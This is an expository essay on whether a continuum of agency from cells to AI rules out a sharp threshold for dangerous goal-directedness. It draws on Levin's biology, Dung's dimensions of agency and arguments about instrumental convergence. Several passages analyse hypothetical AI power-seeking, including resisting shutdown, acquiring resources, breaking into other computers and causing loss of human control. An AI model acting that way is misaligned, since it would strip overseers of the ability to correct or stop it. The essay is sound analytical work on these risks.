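# Does a continuum of agency from cells to AI rule out a sharp threshold for dangerous goal-directedness?

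## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A bacterium swims toward sugar, a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, a chess engine plays toward checkmate, and an AI agent works on a task for several hours. An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser and a code editor. Each of the four tends toward a particular state and corrects course when something pushes it away. The bacterium swims straight for longer when the sugar concentration around it is rising and turns more often when it is falling, so it will still drift toward the sugar if someone moves it to the other side of the dish.

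Hardly anyone worries about the goals of a bacterium or a thermostat, but many people worry that AI agents or their successors could pursue the wrong goals and resist correction. People therefore want to know where, between a thermostat and such an AI, systems begin to have goals. On the graded view, agency comes in degrees, and no line divides systems that have goals from systems that only seem to. Some people infer from this that there is no sharp threshold for danger either.

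### Agency, goal-directedness and the intentional stance

Agency is the capacity of a system to pursue goals by acting on its surroundings. Researchers use the word in many ways, and after long disagreement some now avoid choosing a definition. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) distinguishes agency, which is a capacity, from behaviour, which is how the capacity shows. By this distinction, a sleeping dog still has agency. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), it is fairly uncontroversial in biology that living things are goal-directed. Biologists argue over what the goal-directedness amounts to, and some see it as nothing beyond the working of genetic instructions.

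Goal-directedness is how far a system steers toward certain states from many starting points and despite disturbance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency through cause and effect, illustrate a test for it with Mr Jones, whose grass gets greener when he turns on his sprinkler. Suppose somebody replaces his lawn with a variety that needs less water. If he then waters less, he was watering in order to make the grass green, and it makes sense to speak of a goal. If he waters as much as before, greener grass was only a side effect of his habits. The test doesn't require access to his mind, and one can run a version of it on a bacterium or a piece of software. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, and they count everything "from bacteria to humans" as an agent of some sort.

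A chess engine easily passes this test because it works toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this example to argue that calling a system an agent doesn't require assuming that it "wants" to win.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) uses a narrower notion, "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations, meets this condition, but thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, meets it. AlphaStar executes long and flexible strategies, but it is unclear whether it represents their long-term consequences. He allows that resemblance to human planning comes on a spectrum.

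The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency from the observer's point of view. To adopt the intentional stance toward a system is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone who knows exactly how a chess program works can in principle calculate its next move from the design, but the opponent at the board can't, and does better to ask which move a player who wanted to win would choose. On Dennett's account, it doesn't matter whether the program "really" has intentions. According to Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance*, a system counts as an intentional system if treating it as a rational agent lets you predict it, and good chess computers meet this condition.

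In a thin sense, a thermostat can also be described as having beliefs and goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes a thermostat that closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there. Most readers feel that something has gone wrong by the time the thermostat is said to think. Defenders of the graded view have to explain that feeling without drawing a line between the thermostat and the chess player.

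### Why power helps with almost any large goal

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with many goals. The usual reason for expecting it from capable AI agents is instrumental convergence, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake), so we can predict that an agent will pursue them even if we know almost nothing about its final goals. The plainest example is staying in operation, since a robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off. The standard lists also include keeping one's goals unaltered, getting more resources and information, and improving one's own abilities. Nearly all of these intermediate goals are ways of having more power.

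Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes this idea. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, always taking the branch with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, he draws those values at random. Any assignment of values is possible, and each is as probable as the same values shuffled among the outcomes. A convergent instrumental goal is then, roughly, one that such a randomly generated agent is more likely than not to pursue.

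A toy case shows why the agent tends to keep its options open. Suppose it must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door leads to a further choice between B and C. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it goes right with probability 2/3. With *n* outcomes behind the right door, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 90% for nine outcomes. The agent places no value on having options as such, but goes right because its favourite is probably there.

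The toy case also shows a limit of this reasoning. If there are two outcomes behind each door, counting options doesn't help predict which door the agent will take. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks all the choices an agent might face, so in many situations predicting its behaviour requires knowing something about its final goals. He thinks convergent goals predict behaviour better for agents with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Others are more sceptical. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power-seeking is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the earlier mathematical theorems on power-seeking don't support fears of catastrophe.

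Carlsmith describes an experiment that illustrates the mechanism on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team earned reward for handling the objects. The hiders nevertheless learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it in their room. Controlling the objects helped each team achieve its goal. Carlsmith adds that one can't tell how much planning to attribute to these systems.

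Unwanted behaviour is a wider category than power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of them because its objectives are flawed. That is harmful, perhaps very harmful, but the system uses only the powers it already has, and its operators can correct it. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

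According to Tarsney, the argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe needs two further premises. The first is that it is hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that training has removed its tendency to seek power. The second is that a power-seeking agent with superhuman abilities would be a catastrophic risk, for instance because its success would leave people with no power.

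### What would make goal-directedness dangerous

Instrumental convergence hardly applies to a thermostat, which has no use for money and couldn't pursue it if it did. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes two conditions for the argument to apply to an agent. The agent's final goals must be large enough in scale for power to help achieve them, and it must recognise the intermediate goals that would help and pursue them even when that leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo calls this combination goal-directed agency. It is a much more demanding notion than the ability to steer despite disturbances, which a bacterium has.

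Ngo breaks agency down into six abilities: understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it; considering a wide range of plans, including long ones; choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes; being sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future; being unified behind the plan one judges best; and adapting that plan as circumstances change. He treats each ability as a separate spectrum. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator chooses by outcomes to a small degree, since it reroutes drivers around traffic, and most animals have several of the abilities to various degrees. The content of a system's goals also matters, since a highly agentic AI system whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence.

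The chess engine plans by any ordinary standard, since it examines long sequences of moves and picks the best. But its plans consist only of chess moves, so it never considers acquiring a second computer, even though that would help it win. The AI agent with a web browser and a company's payment card can at least represent that kind of step and could carry it out. It is much harder to judge whether the agent has goals that would call for that step.

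Ngo distinguishes three ways AI systems might gain power. They might seek it as a means to something else, seek it for its own sake, or be given it by people without having sought it. The third matters for the last of the terms.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether it happens suddenly or gradually. Definitions vary, and a survey in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a good guide to mainstream expert usage, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario requires a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The report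 discusses *active* loss of control, in which systems work to undermine oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI systems for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the early safety literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. Later writers also recognised losses of control that accumulate. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where they define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people in a household or a civilisation can have more or less control, and they can lose it without any AI system gaining it.

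### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the argument against a sharp threshold is short.

1. Agency is one graded property, which runs from cells through animals to AI systems.
2. No point on this scale separates systems that only seem to have goals from systems that really have them.
3. The danger that a system poses rises with its place on the scale.
4. A danger that rises with a gradual property cannot begin sharply.

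So there is no sharp threshold at which an AI system's goal-directedness becomes dangerous.

The idea of a single scale owes most today to the biologist Michael Levin, who told Thought Economics in an undated interview that a continuum is the "null hypothesis" and that anyone who believes in sharp categories has to argue for them. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) suggests that the continuum might begin below the single cell. Levin also rejects the division between real and seeming goals. His *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* describes the wish for a clean separation between real beings and "as-if" minds as a leftover from pre-scientific times. Dennett had earlier reached much the same view. A critical blog post titled *The Intentional Stance* (2014) describes his position as holding that there is no "magic moment" at which a complex system turns into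 a real rational agent.

The link between agency and danger comes from the AI safety literature. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, warn that more agentic systems pose additional dangers, because a goal-directed system whose goals conflict with human interests could become a capable adversary.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook, since the conclusion is about danger and seems to need only the other three premises. But without premise 2, someone could accept that steering ability rises smoothly from cells to machines and still hold that danger starts where real goals start. If premise 2 is true, there is no such place. Premise 4 states the inference, which depends on how one understands two terms. A vague boundary has clear cases on both sides but no exact dividing point. A switching point is where a gradual change in some quantity brings an abrupt change.

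People who accept the conclusion can draw opposite lessons from it. Some may decide that concern is always warranted. If there is no line, no system is clearly below it, so today's agents, and even yesterday's recommendation algorithms, already carry some of the danger, and waiting for a decisive moment is a mistake. Chin and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the potential for losing control to AI has existed for a long time, at levels far below superintelligence. Others may decide that concern is never especially warranted. If an AI agent is a few steps from a thermostat on a continuum with no thresholds, then no moment calls for alarm if the moment before it did not. Levin's remark to Thought Economics that almost every problem AI raises is an ancient human one can be read this way, though he is hardly complacent, since he calls learning to relate to unfamiliar minds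 an existential-level task.

Two rival views conflict with an early step in the argument. The first is the tool view, which holds that AI systems have no goals of their own and only serve the purposes of the people who build and use them. On this view, a chess engine doesn't aim at checkmate, just as a calculator doesn't want the answer to a sum, and any goal the machine appears to have belongs to its makers or users.

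On the step view, a system has real goals only once it gains some definite capacity, which AI systems might gain. One proposed capacity is organising one's action around an aim, which marks the beginning of agency in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) and excludes thermostats. Another is learning through interaction with the physical world. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) offers this as a possible requirement for agency in engineered systems, though it already attributes agency to bacteria.

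## The biological argument for a continuum from cells to machines

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University who first trained as a computer scientist, thinks that cells regrowing a limb have something important in common with an animal looking for food, since both work toward a particular outcome and correct course when something goes wrong. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he turned this idea into a framework for comparing agents of any kind.

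Several of its tenets bear on whether there is a threshold. Cognition forms a continuum, with no sharp line between real cognition and "just physics". Neither what a system is made of nor whether it evolved or was engineered determines how much agency it has. The core of being a "self" is the ability to pursue goals, and one self can contain others, as a body with large goals contains cells with smaller ones. Finally, people have to find out how much agency a given system has by testing which ways of predicting and influencing it work best, because philosophy can't settle the question.

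Levin takes the word "goal" from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A goal in this sense is a state that a system works toward by comparing it with the current state and acting to reduce the difference. The system needn't know that it has a goal, so a thermostat qualifies. Levin suggests that simple circuits like this, which hold some quantity steady, are the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He also recommends dropping the quotation marks around words like "knows" when describing simple systems. In his view, knowing and "knowing" differ only in how useful it is to describe the system that way.

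### Persuadability

Levin's persuadability scale orders systems by the kind of intervention that lets an outsider best predict and control them with the least effort and knowledge. He marks four points along the scale.

A mechanical clock is at one end of the continuum. Rewards and arguments have no effect on it, so changing its behaviour means rebuilding part of the mechanism, which takes detailed knowledge of how it works. Next is a homeostatic circuit such as a thermostat. Someone who knows how to set its target can change what it does without knowing how the heating reaches that target. Further along is a trainable animal, whose owner can shape its behaviour with rewards without knowing how its brain changes in response. A person is at the other end, and a rational argument can change their plans and values.

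The further along this scale a system is, the less an outsider needs to know about its insides to control it, because the system does more of the processing itself. Levin gives the example of pigeons that learned to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. A trainer only needs food to teach them this, but somebody who tried to produce the same behaviour by controlling individual neurons would have to read the visual input, sort it correctly, and drive the muscles that take the bird to the right button. Levin doubts that anyone will manage the neural approach in our lifetimes.

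People can place a system too high or too low on the continuum. Levin sees no use in supposing that a thermos knows whether to keep a drink hot or cold, because basic thermodynamics completely explains what it does. He also warns against attributing "hopes and dreams to thermostats or simple AIs". He thinks, however, that biologists have underrated gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually assume that changing such a network means changing its genes. But Chis-Ciure and Levin describe computer models of these networks in which repeated stimulation produces several kinds of learning, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs. At first, stimulating one gene has no effect on a response gene. After the experimenter stimulates that gene together with another that does trigger the response, the first gene triggers the response alone. If real networks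 behave like the models, doctors might be able to train them with timed doses of a drug.

### The cognitive light cone

The cognitive light cone is the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. Levin (2019) introduced the term in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* by analogy with physics, where an event's light cone marks the limits of what it can influence and what can influence it. The size of a system's cognitive light cone depends on its goals, not on how far it can sense. A telescope, for example, detects galaxies but doesn't work to change anything in them.

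A single cell has a tiny light cone. It regulates its own metabolism and acidity within a few microns, with a few minutes of memory and anticipation. A salamander's limb has a much larger one. If someone amputates the limb at any point, the remaining cells regrow what is missing and stop when the limb is complete. No single cell can represent the length of a limb or the number of its fingers. Levin, quoted in Thought Economics, calls the correct limb a "massive goal memory" that only the group can hold. He thinks the cells hold it in their electrical activity. Nearly all cells, not only neurons, have electrical properties and connections that let them exchange signals.

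Larger animals have larger cones. A rat can remember and plan a little, but according to Levin it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. People can work for outcomes they won't live to see. The cone can also shrink. Levin's undated essay *The Space Of Possible Minds* describes cancer cells as cells that have disconnected from the body's network and gone back to pursuing cell-sized goals, treating the rest of the body as their surroundings. He says these cells have smaller selves but are no more selfish than before.

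The light cone is closer to what worries AI safety researchers than persuadability is. Ngo's condition that an agent's goals be large enough in scale for power to help achieve them is nearly a condition on the size of its light cone. Greater persuadability may even make a system less dangerous, because a system that responds to good arguments is easier to correct than one that has to be rebuilt.

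### Evidence from bodies that rebuild themselves

If Levin's continuum exists, goal-directed behaviour should appear in living things much simpler than animals with brains. His main evidence is that groups of cells reach the same anatomical result from very different starting points. When experimenters grafted salamander tails onto the animals' flanks, the tails slowly turned into limbs, which is what belongs there. When experimenters scrambled tadpoles' faces, the eyes and jaws travelled along unnatural paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face.

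The kidney tubules of newts are another example. In cross-section, a tubule is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes how researchers produced newts with extra copies of the genome, which makes the cells bigger. Fewer cells then made up each ring, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to make a tube. The tissue reached the same shape by a different molecular mechanism.

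Many biologists accept all of these results but deny that anything here has a goal. They would say that cells follow local chemical rules and that a complicated shape is the outcome. A stored target that one can alter separately from the machinery that reaches it would be a reason to say that there is a goal. Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment, seem to have such a target. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, a stable electrical pattern in the worm's tissue sets how many heads it will grow if injured, and experimenters can rewrite that pattern. A worm with one head can carry a pattern for a different number, and the difference will show only when someone cuts it. Rewriting the pattern is like turning the dial on a thermostat. This is probably the best evidence in the biological case, since it is hard to describe the result without mentioning a target.

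Another planarian experiment seems more impressive but is harder to interpret. Experimenters put planarians into a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that let potassium in and out of cells, and the worms' heads rapidly disintegrated. The worms then grew new heads that tolerated barium and differed from ordinary ones in the activity of only a handful of genes out of many thousands. Planarians don't meet barium in nature, and their cells don't multiply fast enough for natural selection among cells to explain the result. Levin therefore describes the cells as finding a solution to a new problem in a vast space of possible gene settings. He also suggests a less exotic explanation, that the cells may recognise barium's effects as over-excitation, a stress their ancestors did face, and reuse an existing response.

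Chis-Ciure and Levin try to quantify this ability by estimating the resources a random search would need to reach the solution, dividing by the resources the organism uses, and taking the logarithm. By their estimates, amoebas following a chemical trail and planarians adapting to barium are between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient as random search. These figures rule out blind search, which few people believed in to begin with. A reflex that evolution had tuned well would also beat random search by a wide margin, and the size of the margin depends on how many possibilities the observer counts.

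The same paper discusses Adams's objection that finding learning and decisions in cells stretches these words, because genuine cognition needs representations that are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the planarian's pattern represents a state that doesn't yet exist, and that tissues sometimes misread such patterns and build the wrong thing. The paper also cites a review by Loy and colleagues, which found that some experiments on learning in single-celled organisms failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult but remain optimistic. The replication failures don't affect the regeneration results, but they weaken the claim that single cells learn as animals do.

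### New organisms and old algorithms

Levin's laboratory, together with Josh Bongard's and others, made living things with no history of natural selection. They were trying to get around a sceptic who could say that salamanders regrow limbs because selection favoured those that did, and that no goal is involved beyond this history. The researchers made xenobots from frog embryo cells and anthrobots from adult human windpipe cells. Without altering the genes or adding a scaffold, they separated the cells from their usual neighbours and let them assemble into something new. Levin told Thought Economics that there have never been xenobots before, so there has never been selection for being a good one, and yet they have "all sorts of interesting properties".

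The interview doesn't specify the properties, so it doesn't establish that xenobots pursue goals. Xenobots also have an evolutionary history, because their cells come from a lineage that selection has shaped for billions of years. But they do show that the behaviour of an assembled system can go beyond what selection favoured or a designer intended.

Levin wanted to test the same idea where no undiscovered biology could be at work. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used sorting algorithms, which are short procedures for putting a list in order. Bubble sort, for example, goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Normally one central program does all the swapping. Zhang and colleagues instead treated each number in a list of 100 as a "cell" with its own copy of a rule for when to trade places. They did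 this for bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort. They also "froze" some cells, which then failed to move when the rule required it, as a damaged cell in a body might. With frozen cells in the list, all three distributed versions left fewer numbers out of order than the ordinary versions did.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what psychologists call delayed gratification, which is moving away from a goal to make greater progress later. Sometimes a list became less sorted for a few steps before it improved. They divided the net gain in order after such a setback by the order lost. For distributed bubble sort, this ratio rose steadily from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and for selection sort there was no clear trend. They conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles rather than at random.

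The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The index measures how much the program gains from setbacks, not how often they occur, and it was already above zero when there were no obstacles. The paper's own illustration can also be explained without any cell keeping track of how sorted the list is. A cell holding the number 3 can't enter the third position because a frozen cell occupies it, so it takes the fourth, and the list is less sorted until the 5 and the 6 have moved.

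Zhang and colleagues stress that the cells never check whether a move had the desired effect, and they call the algorithms "purely open-loop with no feedback". This seems to conflict with Levin's definition of goal-directedness, which requires a feedback system. A defender could answer that each cell compares itself with its neighbours before it moves, which is a kind of local feedback. But then the goals belong to the cells, and it is unclear what we gain by saying that the list has a goal.

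Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different algorithms in one list. Unexpectedly, cells with the same algorithm clustered together during sorting, although no cell could detect which algorithm its neighbours followed. Random mixing would give a clustering score of 0.5. As a control, they gave cells different labels but the same algorithm.

| Mixture of cells | Peak clustering, same algorithm under two labels | Peak clustering, two different algorithms |
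|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest an ordinary explanation for this too. Selection sort needs less than half as many swaps as the other two algorithms, so its cells reach their places early and sit together until the slower cells catch up. A further experiment fits this explanation. In it, many cells held the same number, so they could stay clustered without being out of order. Clusters lasted to the end in both mixtures that included selection sort, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which work at similar speeds.

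Levin told Thought Economics that these algorithms "do things that are not in the code". Zhang and colleagues write in the paper that there is "no magic here" and that everything that happens follows from the rules. Both can be true if "not in the code" means that no line of the program mentions clustering. The study is good evidence that reading a program's instructions may not reveal all of its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the additional behaviour is a goal.

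### Every person began as one cell

Besides these experiments, Levin offers three general arguments for the continuum, and the simplest is based on human development. Every person starts as an egg cell, which chemistry seems able to explain, and ends up with hopes and plans. Pezzulo and Levin point out that embryology has found no step at which a "blob of chemicals" suddenly acquires a mind. If there is no such step, they reason, mind must have developed gradually from something simpler.

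The argument counts against the view that minds arrive in an instant. But a gradual process can produce something that was absent at the start. Lungs develop with no exact minute at which they first appear, yet a fertilised egg doesn't have a small amount of lung. Someone could argue that goals also develop gradually in something that had none to begin with.

Levin would answer that an embryo without lungs doesn't breathe at all, but an egg cell already pursues goals in a simple way, since it regulates its own chemistry. That is a good answer, but it relies on the evidence that cells pursue goals, not on the fact that development is gradual.

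### Evolution moved in small steps

The evolutionary argument has the same form on a longer timescale. Levin finds it implausible that parents without "true cognition" ever had offspring with it. He also challenges those who think that organisms really care about things while AI systems only act as if they did. He asks them whether fish care, or single cells, or mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of our cells that were once independent organisms. People who believe in a sharp line don't agree on where to draw it, and he takes this as a sign that there isn't one.

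The disagreement could also mean that the line is vague or hard to find. And small steps between generations don't guarantee that every ancestor had a little of what its descendants have. In Levin's own account, electrical signalling coordinated metabolism in colonies of bacteria, then controlled anatomy in the first many-celled bodies, and only later controlled movement. This shows that brains reuse very old parts, but not that those parts were already doing, in a small way, what brains do. Levin says that every capacity "emerged from simpler variants", but he lists this as a core assumption, not a result.

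Levin gave Thought Economics these two arguments for calling the continuum the null hypothesis. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof if the disputed claim is that minds appeared suddenly. It is less reasonable if the claim is that brains can do something cells can't do to any degree, because that could be true however slowly brains evolved.

Levin himself seems to allow for a lowest level with no goals at all. In the same interview he describes a hierarchy of machines that starts with mechanisms too simple to hold anything steady, "where you really can say nothing knows anything". Yet in his 2022 paper he holds that a minimal goal-directedness exists throughout physics. If those simplest mechanisms have no goals, a clock and a thermostat differ in kind, even if nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies.

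### Hybrids can fill the gaps

AI systems neither develop from embryos nor evolve from earlier organisms, so Levin uses hybrids to connect them to living things. Engineers have already joined animal brains to robot bodies, and a dish of cultured neurons has learned to fly a flight simulator. People live with insulin pumps and cochlear implants. Levin imagines a series that runs from a person who is 5% machine to a robot with a few human brain cells, and he asks how many living cells a robot would need before it had true cognition. Since no particular number is a plausible answer, he concludes that there is no line.

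The example is a good argument against the view that being made of cells is what matters. But few of Levin's opponents would use the percentage of living tissue as their criterion. They would ask what the parts do and how they work together. If real goals require a particular organisation, such as a system that models the results of its actions, then replacing a person's arm with a robot arm changes nothing, while replacing a small amount of the right brain tissue might change a great deal. A series of hybrids arranged by percentage would cross the boundary between having and lacking real goals at different points depending on which parts the engineers replaced first, so it would tell us little about whether the boundary exists.

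The argument also assumes that engineers could build working examples at every point between any two systems. A mouse and a language model differ in more than their materials, and it isn't clear what would lie halfway between them. Even if engineers built the whole series, the middle cases would show only that some systems are hard to classify.

### Whether the scale measures the system or the observer

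Persuadability itself is also open to doubt, because a system's place on the scale depends on which method gives the best prediction and control for the effort, and that depends partly on who is doing the predicting. If neuroscientists learned to steer pigeons easily, neuron by neuron, pigeons might move toward the clock end of the scale without having changed. A person who has never heard of thermodynamics might do best by treating a thermos flask as though it knew things.

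Levin accepts in his 2022 paper that estimates of intelligence reveal as much about the observer as about the system. He writes in a later essay that words like "machine" and "learning agent" indicate the tools somebody plans to use with a system, not what it really is. His position is close to Dennett's. The choice of approach isn't arbitrary, because experiments can show that one works better than another, given a set of tools and a body of knowledge.

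If Levin's scale records which descriptions are useful, its smoothness shows only that usefulness varies smoothly. The systems themselves might still differ sharply, so the scale is less useful for settling whether there is a line between seeming and real goals. Its far waypoint also seems to require a fact about the system beyond usefulness, since Levin says that a persuadable agent must comprehend an argument and not merely be "triggered by signals". For example, if a chatbot changes its answer when a user objects, the objection has worked as a method of control whether the chatbot was persuaded or triggered. The objection's usefulness to the user therefore can't settle which happened.

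Levin describes the scale more cautiously than the four-premise argument does. He denies that it is a ladder of evolutionary progress, because evolution can move a species in any direction along it. He also uses "degree of cognition" as shorthand for the size and shape of many capacities, so he wouldn't accept without qualification that agency is one graded property.

### Where Levin places AI systems

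Levin rejects the idea that a language model can't have a mind because it is a machine, and asks what is supposed to be special about proteins. He tells Thought Economics that if six lines of bubble sort can surprise us, we should be humble about a model with a trillion parameters. In the sorting study, the interesting behaviour was what the algorithms did alongside the task the programmers had set. By analogy, he concludes that the words a language model produces may have little to do with whatever mind it has, since people trained it to produce them. He gives no weight as evidence to a model's statement that it is only a language model. He says that whether a model's words match what is going on inside it is an open scientific question.

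By the same reasoning, a model's claim to have wishes or fears would not be evidence that it has them. Bubble sort is also far from being a mind. The study found side effects that nobody had programmed, which is a reason to look for side effects in larger systems but not to expect a mind behind them.

Levin is more guarded about existing systems in his essays. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he says he is not claiming that current AI architectures have anything like a human mind or use the self-construction processes that produce agency in living things. Living bodies consist of parts with their own goals at every level, while today's AI systems run on reliable parts with little agency. In the later essay, he calls it premature to say where any given AI system falls on the spectrum.

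Pezzulo and Levin extend the light cone to machines in more detail. They define intelligence as solving problems flexibly, and on that definition some AI systems and robots qualify, although a simple loop of code that runs through a list may not. They still see large differences. Organisms set their own goals, while people supply AI systems with goals and data. Organisms also have to build and maintain themselves from unreliable parts, and they go on learning and finding new problems throughout their lives. Pezzulo and Levin judge that this combination remains "largely unparalleled" in current AI. The judgement mixes two kinds of difference. How flexibly a system learns or explores is a matter of performance, which could change with the next generation of models, but whether it maintains its own body is a matter of how it is built. (Levin's laboratory receives funding from Astonishing Labs,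 a company that hopes to develop AI inspired by biology, so he has some interest in the thought that biology still has lessons to offer.)

Other researchers take the continuum as a reason to measure AI systems more carefully. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) want to profile a system's dispositions, such as how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer, instead of asking whether it is intelligent. They place bacteria, crows, children and language models in different regions of one space of abilities. They insist that the abilities still differ, and that a chatbot's suggestibility is not the same as a person's, even where similar tests are useful for both. They read Levin's framework as requiring researchers to draw more distinctions, and they warn that without tests to draw them, the continuum could remain an inspiring but ambiguous metaphor.

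## Whether agency is one scale or several, and how degrees are measured

Premise 1 requires a single scale of agency, on which any two systems either tie or have a definite order. Agency could come in degrees without meeting this requirement. Height works this way, but physical fitness doesn't, because a marathon runner and a weightlifter are both fit and there may be no answer to which is fitter. If agency is more like fitness, premise 3 is doubtful too, since danger can't rise with a system's place on the scale if the system has no single place.

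### Five dimensions of agency

The philosopher Leonard Dung describes agency along five dimensions in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A system's agency profile is how much it has of each dimension.

Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension of agency. Dung follows Dennett in attributing a goal to a system wherever doing so helps people predict, understand or control it. By this minimal standard, every living thing is goal-directed, and so is a chess engine. A higher degree involves goal-directed control, which means choosing an action by representing its outcome and the value of that outcome.

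Autonomy is the ability to function without deliberate intervention by others. At minimum, an autonomous system can start acting on its own. All animals can do this, and so can a program that plays a video game continuously. Televisions and chatbots can't, because someone has to switch them on or prompt them. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers or genes built in. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they behave flexibly and gain new preferences during their lives.

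Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else as an intermediary. Dung measures it by how much the system depends on a person. A system has no efficacy if it only supplies information for a person to act on. It has a low degree if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and a high degree if it acts successfully on the physical world alone. A program that acts only in a virtual world also has a low degree. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on every other dimension of agency.

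Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, and a system has more of it the further ahead it can plan. In the minimal case, the system has learned that a state can have instrumental value, meaning that it can be worth reaching because of what it makes possible later. Scrub jays are Dung's animal example. Software trained by reinforcement learning also qualifies, because it is trained to maximise total reward over many steps rather than immediate reward. Hard-wired sequences of behaviour don't count, however long they are.

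Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too. Dung doesn't make conscious experience a condition of intentionality or of any other dimension. If he did, every dispute about which beings are conscious would also be a dispute about which are agents.

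### Systems that nobody can rank

Dung wrote before today's AI agents were common, but his definitions extend to them. The table applies his definitions to four systems. Some entries are his own judgements, such as that a chatbot without tools has no autonomy or efficacy, and the AI agent column is an extrapolation.

| | Bacterium | Chess engine | Chatbot without tools | AI agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
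| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Yes, and it compares the outcomes of moves | Minimal: predicting text accurately | Yes, and it keeps working toward its task after errors |
| Autonomy | Starts acting by itself but learns little | None: waits for a game | None: waits for a prompt | Partial: needs a task, then runs alone for hours |
| Efficacy | Acts directly on its surroundings | Low: acts only on a virtual board | None: a person has to act on the text | Some: runs code and sends messages, often under supervision |
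| Planning | None | Yes, if it learned to play from experience | Limited | Yes, over tasks that take hours |
| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear | Unclear |

Under Dung's rule for comparing whole profiles, system A has more agency than system B if A has at least as much on every dimension and more on at least one. By this rule, the AI agent has more agency than the chatbot. But the bacterium and the chess engine can't be ranked, because only the engine plans and only the bacterium acts unprompted on the physical world. The bacterium and the chatbot can't be ranked either, for much the same reason.

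Even a bacterium and an AI agent may be impossible to rank by agency. The agent is far better at planning, but the bacterium starts its own activity and can act on its surroundings without being given access. The agent could still rank higher on every measure if being left running around the clock counts as starting its own activity, and if changing files counts for as much as swimming toward sugar.

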